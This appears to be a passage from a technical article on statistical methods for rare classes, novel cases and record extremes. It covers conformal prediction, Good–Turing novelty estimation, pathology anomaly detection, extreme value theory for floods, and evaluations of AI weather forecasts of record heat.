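Ding and colleagues proposed clustered conformal prediction, which sets one threshold for each group of classes. The method uses part of the calibration data to group classes whose scores have similar distributions. It then pools each group's remaining cases and applies the same formula to them to get the group's threshold.

A class with 50 calibration cases usually has enough data to be grouped with similar classes. The threshold that caused the problem, computed from all classes together, still applies to a class with three cases or none, because it has too few scores to show which classes it resembles.

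The 90% guarantee applies to each group on average. For a single class in the group, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest difference between the score distributions of any two classes in the group, measured as the biggest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. Nobody knows ε in practice, and estimating it for a rare class would require more data than the class has.

Clustering works well when classes have few examples, but not very few. With about 20 cases per class on ImageNet, clustering left the coverage of a typical class 3.9 percentage points away from 90%, compared with 5.2 for a shared threshold and 5.4 for separate thresholds. The average set grew only from 1.9 labels to 2.7. On Pl@ntNet-300K, clustering did not help the rarest species. The average set size stayed at 1.57, and about 40% of species still had coverage of 50% or less.

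### Making it easier to list rare classes

A classifier tends to give rare classes very low probabilities, so a shared cut-off excludes them. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon correct for this with a prevalence-adjusted score,

*s*(*x*, *y*) = −*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to class *y* for case *x*, and *p*(*y*) is the share of training cases in that class. Suppose a model gives 2% to a disease that 0.1% of patients have, and 40% to one that 20% of patients have. The ratios are 20 and 2, so the rare disease enters the set first. If the probabilities were exact, no other method with the same average set size would have a higher average coverage across classes.

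A class's probability cut-off is proportional to its share of the training data and doesn't depend directly on whether it has 0, 3 or 50 calibration cases. On Pl@ntNet-300K, this adjustment raised average coverage across species from 52.5% to 75.5% and cut the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180. The average set grew from 1.57 species to 2.57, so the gain was large for one more species per set. However, the only guarantee is still 90% coverage overall, and any particular species may be among the 180. Users can also give chosen classes extra weight. When Ding, Fermanian and Salmon did this for 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species rose and the sets grew only slightly.

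Their other method mixes the class's own threshold with the shared one, *q*:

threshold for class *y* = τ*q_y* + (1 − τ)*q*.

The user chooses τ, the weight on *q_y*, between 0 and 1. When *q_y* is infinite, the method replaces it with 1, the highest possible score. In the nine-patient example, the shared threshold was 0.94, so a disease needed a probability of at least 6%. With τ = 0.99, a disease with zero or three cases would need only 0.06%. For a disease with 50 cases, *q_y* is the 46th smallest score, which would get 99% of the weight.

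Setting τ slightly below 1 makes the sets much smaller. On Pl@ntNet-300K, the average set fell from 780 species at τ = 1 to 7.6 at 0.999 and 4.0 at 0.99. The share of species with coverage of 50% or less rose from zero at τ = 1 to 10% at 0.999 and 15% at 0.99. No single class has a coverage guarantee, and the overall guarantee falls to 1 − 2α, or 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

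Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, make common classes harder to list instead. They divide the classes into a common group, which might account for half of all cases, and a rare group. Each class in the common group gets a penalty if the model ranks it low for the case at hand:

new score = old score + λ × max(rank − *k*, 0).

Classes in the rare group get no penalty, however many calibration cases they have. The shared threshold has to rise to keep overall coverage at 90%, so more rare classes enter the prediction sets.

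On a version of ImageNet with an artificial tail, the penalty narrowed the coverage gap between the common and rare groups from 7.5 points to 1.2, but increased the average set size from 15.4 labels to 17.9. Giving each group its own threshold narrowed the gap nearly as much, to 2.0 points, with an average of 17.2 labels, and it guarantees 90% average coverage within each group. Liu and colleagues also prove that some value of *k* makes the gap no larger than it would be without the penalty. This is a weak result, since a large enough *k* switches the penalty off.

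A softer version scales the penalty by how common each class is. It reduced the average distance between a class's measured coverage and 90% from 18.9 points to 16.0, but the average set grew from 15.3 labels to 37.6. These distances are hard to interpret because there were only 2,453 test images for 1,000 classes. If every class had a true coverage of exactly 90% and two test images, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 16 points.

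### Predicting the threshold from the model's weights

For a class without calibration cases, these methods use only how common the class is. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gets more information from the classifier's last layer, which in a typical image classifier has a row of weights for each class. To score a class, the classifier multiplies the image's features by that row and adds a constant. Classes with similar rows are easy to confuse, so they probably need looser thresholds.

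Octadion and colleagues describe each class by nine numbers. These are the length of its row (treated as a vector), the added constant, six measures of how close the row is to other rows, and how common the class is. The method then has three steps:

1. For each class with at least 25 calibration cases, compute the offset δ*_y* = *q_y* − *q*, which is the class's own threshold minus the shared one. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict the offset from the nine numbers.
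2. Predict an offset *g*(*y*) for every class, including those with no calibration cases, and multiply it by a shrinkage factor λ between 0 and 1. Choose the λ that gives the highest worst-class coverage among classes with calibration data, for the same average set size.
3. Use separate calibration cases to set one number, *c*, that brings overall coverage back to 90%. The prediction set contains every class with *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q* + λ*g*(*y*) + *c*.

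A class with zero or three cases gets its threshold entirely from the regression's prediction. A class with 50 cases does too, but its cases also help fit the regression.

Shrinking the predicted offsets is essential. On ImageNet, the method set λ to 0.1 every time, and using the full offsets instead lowered worst-class coverage by 58 points. Because worst-class coverage depends on the largest mistake, one badly predicted class can undo the benefit of many good predictions.

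In the main experiment, Octadion and colleagues deleted all the calibration cases for 300 ImageNet classes. They compared methods at the same average set size, 1.22 labels, because any method can raise coverage by listing more labels. Predicted Class Correction raised coverage for the worst-covered of the 300 classes by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). An oracle, a hypothetical method given the test labels and each class's exact offset, gained 14.0 points, so Predicted Class Correction achieved 42% of the possible gain. The best of eight existing methods gained 1.6 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

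In one run, the class with the lowest coverage was a type of audio equipment. The classes with the nearest weights were also audio equipment, and the regression loosened the class's threshold from 0.966 to 0.981. This raised its coverage from 66% to 75%, while the oracle reached 80%. Because the average set size was fixed, raising coverage for some classes meant lowering it for others. Coverage rose for 11% of the 300 classes and fell, usually by very little, for 43%.

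The gain may not extend to classes that are really rare, because the classifier had trained on plenty of images of each of the 300 classes. Weights learned from only a few images look different, and the gain disappeared when Octadion and colleagues distorted the ImageNet weights to resemble those of Pl@ntNet's rarest species. Grouping classes with similar weights and giving each group one threshold gained 0.054, so the regression may not be necessary. The researchers also adjusted every method's thresholds to equalise set sizes. Without that adjustment, the predicted thresholds gave sets of 2.31 labels on average, compared with 1.21 for the shared threshold, and the 90% overall guarantee applies to those larger sets.

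That guarantee doesn't extend to a class with no calibration cases. Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage for such a class only by including it in the prediction set regardless of the evidence. The table compares the methods at a 90% target.

| Method | Class with 0 or 3 calibration cases | Class with 50 | Guarantee for a rare class | Average set size (with a shared threshold) |
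|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Always listed | Its own 46th smallest score | 90% | 780 (1.57) |
| Clustered thresholds | Shared threshold | Its group's threshold | None with 0 or 3 cases; otherwise 90% on average over its group | 1.57 (1.57) |
| Prevalence-adjusted score | Cut-off proportional to prevalence | The same | None | 2.57 (1.57) |
| Interpolated thresholds, τ = 0.99 | Listed at 1/100 of the shared cut-off | Mostly its own threshold | None | 3.95 (1.57) |
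| Tail-aware penalty | No penalty if in the rare group | The same | None | 17.9 (15.4) |
| Predicted Class Correction | Predicted from the weights | The same | None | 2.31 (1.21) |

The first four rows give set sizes for Pl@ntNet-300K and the last two for versions of ImageNet. All six methods can list only classes the model was trained on.

### Too few test cases to see an improvement

Predicted Class Correction at first seemed to fail on Pl@ntNet-300K and on iNaturalist-2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Octadion and colleagues traced part of the problem to the test data, in which the median class had three images in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018. With two images for a class, measured coverage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the lowest value among thousands of classes will almost certainly be 0% for any method.

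To find out how many test images per class are enough, they used ImageNet again and limited the number. They conclude that below about 35 per class, even the oracle shows no improvement in worst-class coverage. Their detailed results suggest a more gradual decline. The method's gain became indistinguishable from zero somewhere between 75 and 35 images, while the oracle's gain shrank and reached zero by three. They measured this on one dataset with one coverage target, so 35 is a rough guide.

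Suppose 300 classes each have a true coverage of 90% and 35 independent test cases. The lowest measured coverage among them will usually be below 75%, purely by chance. A method that improves coverage for the class that is truly worst can easily leave this minimum unchanged, so a null result from such a small test can't show whether the method works.

When Octadion and colleagues counted only the 98 Pl@ntNet species with at least 75 test images, they found a gain of 0.019 (interval 0.010 to 0.028). This subset excludes more than nine-tenths of the species, including the rarest.

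On iNaturalist-2018, the method brought no gain even among well-tested classes. The predicted offsets lowered worst-class coverage, so the method set λ = 0 every time and used the shared threshold. Only 79 classes had enough calibration cases to fit the regression, compared with 700 on ImageNet. Even the oracle improved worst-class coverage by only 0.018, so there was also little room for improvement.

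Checking coverage for a rare class can therefore take more cases than setting its threshold. The 27 patients in the ROSAH cohort would be enough to give the disease its own 90% threshold. But even if all 27 went into the test set instead, they would be too few to show reliably whether a new method had improved coverage for the disease.

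## Recognising a case unlike any seen before

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the classes on its list, so a patient whose disease isn't on the list still gets one of the listed diagnoses, possibly with high confidence. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier program for telling two kinds of lung cancer apart, which confidently gave one of those two answers for 21.5% of slides that showed other cancers.

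A prediction set can't help, because it draws on the same list, and even a set that names every class on the list misses a disease that isn't there. The conformal guarantee depends on scoring every possible answer as if it were true, and nobody can score an answer they don't know about. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect on coverage in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. If μ is the chance that the next case belongs to a class absent from the data, coverage can't exceed 1 − μ, and the guaranteed lower limit drops from 1 − α to 1 − α − μ. For example, if 15% of new patients have a disease the system has never met, sets built for 90% coverage will include the correct disease for between 75% and 85% of patients.

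### Counting the kinds seen once

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate μ using only the labels of past cases.

Take *n* past cases and shuffle the next one in among them. The next case is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs once in the combined *n* + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the one that arrived last. So if *S* of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the last arrival is among those is *S*/(*n* + 1). We can't count *S* before the next case arrives, but it differs by at most one from *M*₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once so far. Therefore

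μ ≈ *M*₁/*n*.

Suppose a clinic has diagnosed 200 patients, and 30 diseases have turned up in exactly one patient each. The estimated chance that the next patient has a disease new to the clinic is 30/200, or 15%. The estimate doesn't depend on how many diseases exist or how often the common ones occurred. If cases are independent, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is about 7 percentage points at *n* = 200, so the 15% is rough.

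The estimate also depends on how finely doctors divide diseases, since splitting one disease into subtypes creates more kinds seen once. It also requires a representative sample. Dippel and colleagues' collection of 1,061 stomach slides contains 17 diagnoses that occur once, which gives an estimate of 1.6%. That is probably too high for routine work, because they added rare findings from the hospital's archives. An estimate from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network would be too low, because it could count only the patients it has diagnosed, and patients with undescribed diseases are more likely to remain undiagnosed.

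### Measuring how strange one case looks

Good–Turing estimation gives a rate for all cases together. To pick out the particular patient who is new, a system needs a score for how unusual a case looks, such as its distance from the nearest training cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any such score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of *n* ordinary calibration cases:

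p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1).

A hospital that sets its alarm threshold at 0.05 will have a false alarm rate of at most 5%, averaged over calibration samples. This follows from the same ranking argument that establishes the coverage of prediction sets.

With 19 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and a case gets it only by being more extreme than all 19. An alarm set at 0.01 would never go off, however unusual the patient, because it needs at least 99 calibration cases. Like coverage, the false alarm rate is guaranteed only on average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a higher rate. With 19 independent cases and an alarm at 0.05, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the actual false alarm rate is above 10%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that hold, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration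 sample in use, but these catch somewhat fewer novel cases.

Valid p-values don't show how many new cases the alarm will catch. A score made of random numbers would give valid p-values and detect 5% of new cases. Detection depends on the score, and measuring the detection rate requires examples of new kinds of case, which by definition aren't available. Researchers have to use stand-ins, usually known diseases that they left out of the training data.

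A hospital might also pool the p-values of this month's patients to test whether any of them are unlike any seen before. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent, but these are not, because they share the same calibration cases. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time.

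### Adding "none of these" to a prediction set

Xie and colleagues combine the two ideas by allowing a prediction set to include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every class not yet seen. A set containing A, B and the joker means that the patient has A, B or a condition not yet seen.

The joker goes in unless there is good evidence that the case belongs to a known class. The test therefore starts from the assumption that the case is new, the reverse of the novelty p-value above. Its comparison group is the cases that are the only one of their kind, since they are the best available guide to what a new kind looks like when it first appears. A model trained on the classes seen at least twice scores how familiar each case looks, and then

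p = (1 + number of one-of-a-kind cases that look at least as familiar) / (*n* + 1).

In the clinic with 200 patients and 30 diseases seen once, p can be at most 31/201, or 15.4%, close to the Good–Turing estimate. Its smallest value is 1/201, or 0.5%, for a patient who looks more familiar than all 30. To get 90% coverage, the clinic could split its 10% error allowance equally. It would leave out the joker when p is at most 5%, meaning that no more than nine of the 30 look at least as familiar as the new patient. It would choose the named diseases by ordinary conformal prediction at 95%. The chances of the two kinds of error then add up to at most 10%, provided the cases are exchangeable.

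Xie and colleagues also change how the data are split. If a disease's only patient goes into the calibration set, the model never learns that disease, so they reserve such patients for training and reweight the remaining calibration cases to keep the guarantee. In simulations with 2,000 past cases, the chance that the next case belonged to a new class ranged from under 1% to 43%. As new classes became more common, ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target, while the new method stayed close to it. The results were similar for photographs of 2,000 celebrities with an 80% target. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short when the system had few photographs to learn from, because many test faces belonged to people who weren't in those photographs.

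The method is least useful where new classes are very rare. In the simulations with the lowest chance of a new class, the method always left the joker out, so it never covered a new class. A guarantee of 90% coverage on average allows this, just as it allows a program to miss every case of a rare but listed disease. The version that performed best also lacks an exact guarantee for small samples, because it estimates μ from the data and tunes how to divide the error allowance.

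*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models, whose possible answers nobody can list. Its method asks the model the same question several times and treats each distinct answer as a kind. If ten attempts give one answer seven times and three others once each, the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next answer will be new. The method stops asking when another attempt would barely reduce this estimate, and adds an "Everything Else" label if the estimate is still too high. Because the estimate describes what the model might say next, which can differ from what is true, the method still needs calibration questions with known answers.

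### Cancers from the wrong organ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, tested novelty detection on a lung cancer classifier that can answer only adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Their system, TRUECAM, cuts each slide into small tiles and discards those that don't help distinguish the two cancers. It then gives the slide a novelty score, which in the main version is higher when the classifier is less confident about the tiles. Slides that score above a threshold go to a pathologist, and the rest get a conformal prediction set.

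For the stand-ins, Zhang and colleagues used slides from 631 patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye or uterus. About two-thirds had bladder cancer, which in its aggressive forms can look much like lung cancer. With equal numbers of lung patients and others, and no novelty detection, sets built for 95% coverage covered 47.8% of patients. This is about what would be expected if the sets covered 95% of the lung patients and none of the others.

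The novelty score ranked a foreign slide above a lung slide 94.9% of the time, against 87.6% for an ordinary network. This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. Tightening the threshold to catch nearly all the foreign slides brought coverage back close to 95%, but a threshold that caught 99% of them also rejected 39% of the lung cases. Two larger pathology models, fitted with the same system, reached AUROCs of 96.7% and 98.4%.

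Some foreign slides will always get through, so TRUECAM also enlarges its prediction sets to allow for them, which kept measured coverage near 95% across a wide range of mixtures. A larger set is still wrong for a bladder cancer patient, since it contains two lung cancers instead of one. It helps only because TRUECAM treats a set with both answers as an abstention and passes the slide to a pathologist.

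Zhang and colleagues caution that a threshold may catch these four cancers but miss other foreign slides, and they did not test the system with pathologists at work. The study has since appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where the project is based, reports that the team has extended TRUECAM to a task with 46 cancer classes.

### Rare findings in routine biopsies

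Dippel and colleagues tried to detect the uncommon diseases that turn up among routine stomach and colon biopsies. This is a more ordinary problem than a bladder tumour on a lung cancer slide, and a harder one, because the misplaced tumour is a gross mistake. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases accounted for the remaining 10%.

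Their detector never trains on any of those 56. For the stomach, it learns to distinguish patches of tissue with common findings from patches of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver. The hope is that the features that separate stomach from kidney will also separate common findings from rare ones. A slide's score is the average of its most abnormal 10% of patches. The contrasting images matter a great deal. When Dippel and colleagues used everyday photographs instead of other organs, the AUROC for colon slides was 52%, barely better than guessing. Adding more slides of common findings helped little beyond about 100.

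On 1,973 slides with common findings and 200 with rare ones, the AUROC was 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, it was 94.5% for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon. Malignant tumours were the easiest group to detect.

| Share of rare findings caught | Common stomach cases cleared | Common colon cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
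| 95% | 73% | 38% |
| 99% | 52% | 5% |
| 100% | 36% | 4% |

The colon results are poor largely because of a few subtle conditions. The detector failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line along the tissue surface. It also struggled with two forms of colitis that pathologists confirm with special stains. The first two conditions account for only six of the 100 rare colon slides, but leaving them out raises the share of colon cases cleared, while still catching 95% of rare slides, from 38% to 85%. A detector can miss five slides in 100 and still catch 95%. If six are almost invisible to it, the threshold has to drop far enough to catch one of them, which also flags hundreds of ordinary slides.

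Dippel and colleagues conclude that up to a third of common stomach and colon biopsies could be diagnosed automatically "without the risk of missing" a rarer disease. That claim is too strong, even for the stomach. The threshold caught all 100 rare stomach slides, but by the zero-error bound, zero misses in 100 independent cases is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 3%. The test provides no bound for diseases unlike any it included.

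### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one case in 10,000 is of a new kind, and a detector catches 95% of new cases while giving a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of a million cases, 100 are new and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%,

or about one in 527. The alarm has made a new kind 19 times as likely as before (95% divided by 5%), but 19 times a very small chance is still small.

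For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% with no loss of detection. A novelty p-value can get that low only with at least about 10,500 calibration cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, it does so with these p-values even though they share calibration cases. But to flag a single new case among 10,000 while keeping that share to 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.1/10,000, which requires even more calibration cases, at least 99,999.

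One in 10,000 isn't an extreme assumption. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, a review of 6,245 biopsies from the upper small intestine at one large centre, found lymphoma in 0.10% and flat dysplasia, an early precancerous change, in 0.03%. Both are described in textbooks, and an undescribed disease would presumably be rarer.

The biopsy detector looks much better because it has an easier target. If one stomach case in ten has an uncommon finding, then out of 1,000 cases the detector catches 95 of the 100 uncommon findings and gives about 244 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms are correct. Its alarms can be useful several times a day for flagging cases outside the usual findings, but they are almost worthless as evidence of a disease new to medicine.

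### What to do with an alarm

The easiest response is to withhold the automatic answer and have a person look at the case. This makes sense even if 526 alarms in 527 are false, as long as a closer look takes little effort and a confident wrong answer could do serious harm. At a 5% false alarm rate, a person would review one ordinary case in 20. At TRUECAM's 39%, people would have to review so many ordinary cases that a hospital might doubt the system was worth buying.

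A second check can make the alarm more informative. If another test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the chance of a new kind would rise from 0.19% after one alarm to about 3.5% after two. A second detector looking at the same slide would probably misread the same smudge, so a better check uses different evidence, such as a special stain or a genetic test. It should also rule out ordinary explanations, such as a new scanner or a change in how the laboratory stains its slides. Either can make every patient look unusual, and is a more likely cause of a sudden run of alarms than an outbreak of unknown diseases.

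Hospitals may get more value from the cases that set off no alarm. In the stomach example, about 660 of the 1,000 cases set off none, and only five of those have an uncommon finding, so the chance of one drops from 10% to 0.8%. LMU's *AI in medicine*, a statement from the Munich university involved in the study, estimates that AI could handle a quarter to a third of cases automatically. For the rest, the detector can put the most suspicious slides first and colour the region that raised the score, so the pathologist knows where to start looking.

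Flagged cases are also worth keeping even if a specialist can't explain them. One patient's strange findings may come from a laboratory error or an odd form of a common disease, but a second patient with the same findings is much better evidence of a new disease. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding pathologists' labels for flagged slides to the system's data, so that it gradually learns to handle more kinds of case.

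## Predicting events larger than any on record

A record flood is easier to reason about than an undescribed disease. River flow is a familiar quantity, even at a level nobody has measured there before, so smaller floods may hold some information about a record one. Ordinary conformal prediction can't use that information, because its threshold is always one of the calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration days, its intervals are therefore infinitely wide at any target coverage above about 99.9%. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that flood protection and the reserves of banks and insurers often need such levels, sometimes by law.

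### Extrapolating from the largest cases

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often a quantity will go beyond anything in the data. In its most common method, analysts first choose a high threshold *u* and keep only the values above it, called exceedances. For most well-known distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which these values exceed it approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many different quantities follow the same bell curve.

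If *S* is the quantity, the chance that an exceedance goes beyond some level *y* is

P(*S* > *y*, given *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ(*y* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rare. When ξ is negative, the quantity has a maximum. When ξ is zero, the curve is exponential, so each tenfold drop in probability raises the level by the same amount. When ξ is positive, each tenfold drop raises the level by more than the last.

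To find the level *q* that the quantity exceeds with probability α, multiply the formula by P(*S* > *u*), set the result equal to α and solve:

*q* = *u* + (σ/ξ)[(P(*S* > *u*)/α)^ξ − 1].

For ξ = 0 this becomes *u* + σ ln(P(*S* > *u*)/α). Suppose there are 1,000 calibration scores, 5% of them are above *u* = 10, and σ is 2. For α = 0.0005, or one case in 2,000, the ratio P(*S* > *u*)/α is 100.

| Shape ξ | Level exceeded once in 200 cases | Once in 2,000 | Once in 20,000 |
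|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.2 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 39.8 |
| 0.4 | 17.6 | 36.5 | 84.2 |

The once-in-200 level is within the range of the data, since about five of the 1,000 scores should exceed it. At that level, the choice between ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.4 changes the estimate by only 3 units. At the once-in-2,000 level, it changes the estimate by 17 units.

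The 50 exceedances give little basis for that choice. In large samples, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of exceedances. With *k* = 50 and an estimate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.17, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. The fitted σ tends to fall when the fitted ξ rises, which offsets part of the effect of the higher ξ. A lower threshold would supply more exceedances and narrow the interval, but the estimate could then be wrong because the Pareto curve is a good approximation only far out in the tail.

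A single event can greatly change an official estimate. After Hurricane Harvey, the US weather agency NOAA raised its estimate of the 100-year, 24-hour rainfall around Houston by more than three inches, according to Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. The new estimate was comparable to the old estimate for a 500-year storm.

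### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche, Lam and Engelke combine the Pareto curve with conformal prediction. They fit the curve to the largest calibration scores and use it to estimate a threshold beyond them. Because the best estimate is often too low in small samples, they use the upper end of the threshold's confidence interval instead.

The method splits the allowed error α in two. Let α₁ be the chance that a new score exceeds the true quantile, and α₂ the chance that the confidence interval misses that quantile. The new score is within the upper limit whenever neither error happens. The new case is independent of the calibration sample, so the chance of this is at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), and the user must choose the two so that

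1 − α ≤ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

Splitting α equally makes each probability about α/2. In the example, α = 0.0005 would require a 99.975% confidence limit on the 99.975% quantile. With ξ = 0.2, the best estimate of that quantile is 28.9 instead of 25.1, and the confidence limit is higher still.

Pasche and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and α from 0.001 down to 0.00001, repeating each setting 100 times. The best-estimate threshold gave too little coverage in small samples at the smallest values of α. The most cautious confidence limit, the profile-likelihood limit, reached the target coverage on average in every setting when the underlying forecasts were perfect. With a realistic neural network, it fell slightly short in one setting.

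The calculation was less reliable. With 1,000 cases, which gave only 50 exceedances, the software had numerical trouble calculating the limit in as many as 85% of runs at the strictest level. That fell to 2% or less with 3,163 cases and to zero with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues suggest moving the Pareto threshold slightly or using a limit computed by resampling the data. Resampling always gives an answer, but at the strictest levels its limit covered slightly fewer cases than it should have.

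They also used the method to forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern from upstream rainfall and flow. They calibrated it on ten years of daily data and tested it on the following 38. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season as the forecast, because floods cluster in late spring and summer. At a target coverage of 99.99%, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals. The extreme version gave finite intervals not much wider than the original forecasts, and it met the target with every forecasting model. On 25 July 1973, for example, the river rose above the original forecast's 99.99% limit but stayed within the adjusted one.

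This is encouraging, but 38 years is a short test for a 99.99% limit. A calibrated limit would fail, on average, on only 1.4 of the roughly 13,900 test days. Even if the tested limit had never failed, the zero-error bound would allow a true failure rate of about 0.02%, twice the 0.01% target. A 99.99% limit also still fails about once every 27 years. A limit that fails once in 1,000 years needs an α of about 0.000003, which is stricter than any level in the simulations.

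The guarantee also needs more than exchangeability, the only assumption behind ordinary conformal prediction. The scores have to follow a Pareto distribution above the chosen threshold, and the confidence interval has to contain the true value at its stated rate. The theory supports both only as the sample grows without limit. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee for finite samples, and that no method can have one beyond the range of the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

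Tail fitting cannot protect against changes in the river. Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift, so their test did not include the conditions Bern faces now.

### AI forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Extreme value theory makes an explicit assumption about the tail of the distribution. A neural network also extrapolates when the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data, but nobody chose how it does so.

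*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based model. It counts a record whenever the weather at a grid point passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points. Most of the AI models beat HRES over all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time.

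The AI models forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES has no such cap because it computes the next state of the atmosphere from equations for air motion and heat flow, which still hold at temperatures that have never been recorded. A neural network fits a flexible function to past weather, which does not constrain it where there was no data.

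The forecasts may also be muted because engineers usually train these models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C, the best forecast by that measure is 37°C, which won't happen. HRES produces one possible outcome, so it sometimes forecasts 40°C and is sometimes wrong.

Checking forecasts only on days when a record fell favours the bolder model, because false alarms don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a study that shares its second author with the original one, counted both kinds of error for 2022. These are the results for heat records, over lead times from one to ten days:

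| Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES caught the most records but also forecast 50% more than occurred. It ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, and last at longer lead times on a score that includes false alarms. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, whereas a heatwave warning service would probably want to penalise misses more heavily. Biegert and colleagues also assessed information and calibration separately, and found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based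 Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model before scoring it, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including for records.

The scoring may not explain the whole gap, however. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that account for false alarms, and HRES still did better.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The comparison used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext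 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24%, and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut its misses to 9–16%, which suggests that much of its error was a bias that could be corrected using past errors. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, while WeatherNext 2 forecast them at nearly the right rate.

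These rankings depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's own weather analyses, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both AI models on record heat in some comparisons. Against weather station measurements, a more independent check, the AI models again did better, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. Their evidence indicates that any such weakness did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

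### Storms stronger than any in training

A model trained on weather from the whole planet may already have trained on temperatures as high as a local heat record. The temperature that set London's record on 19 July 2022 would have been ordinary for a summer day in many other places. A harder test removes the strongest events from the training data, wherever they occurred.

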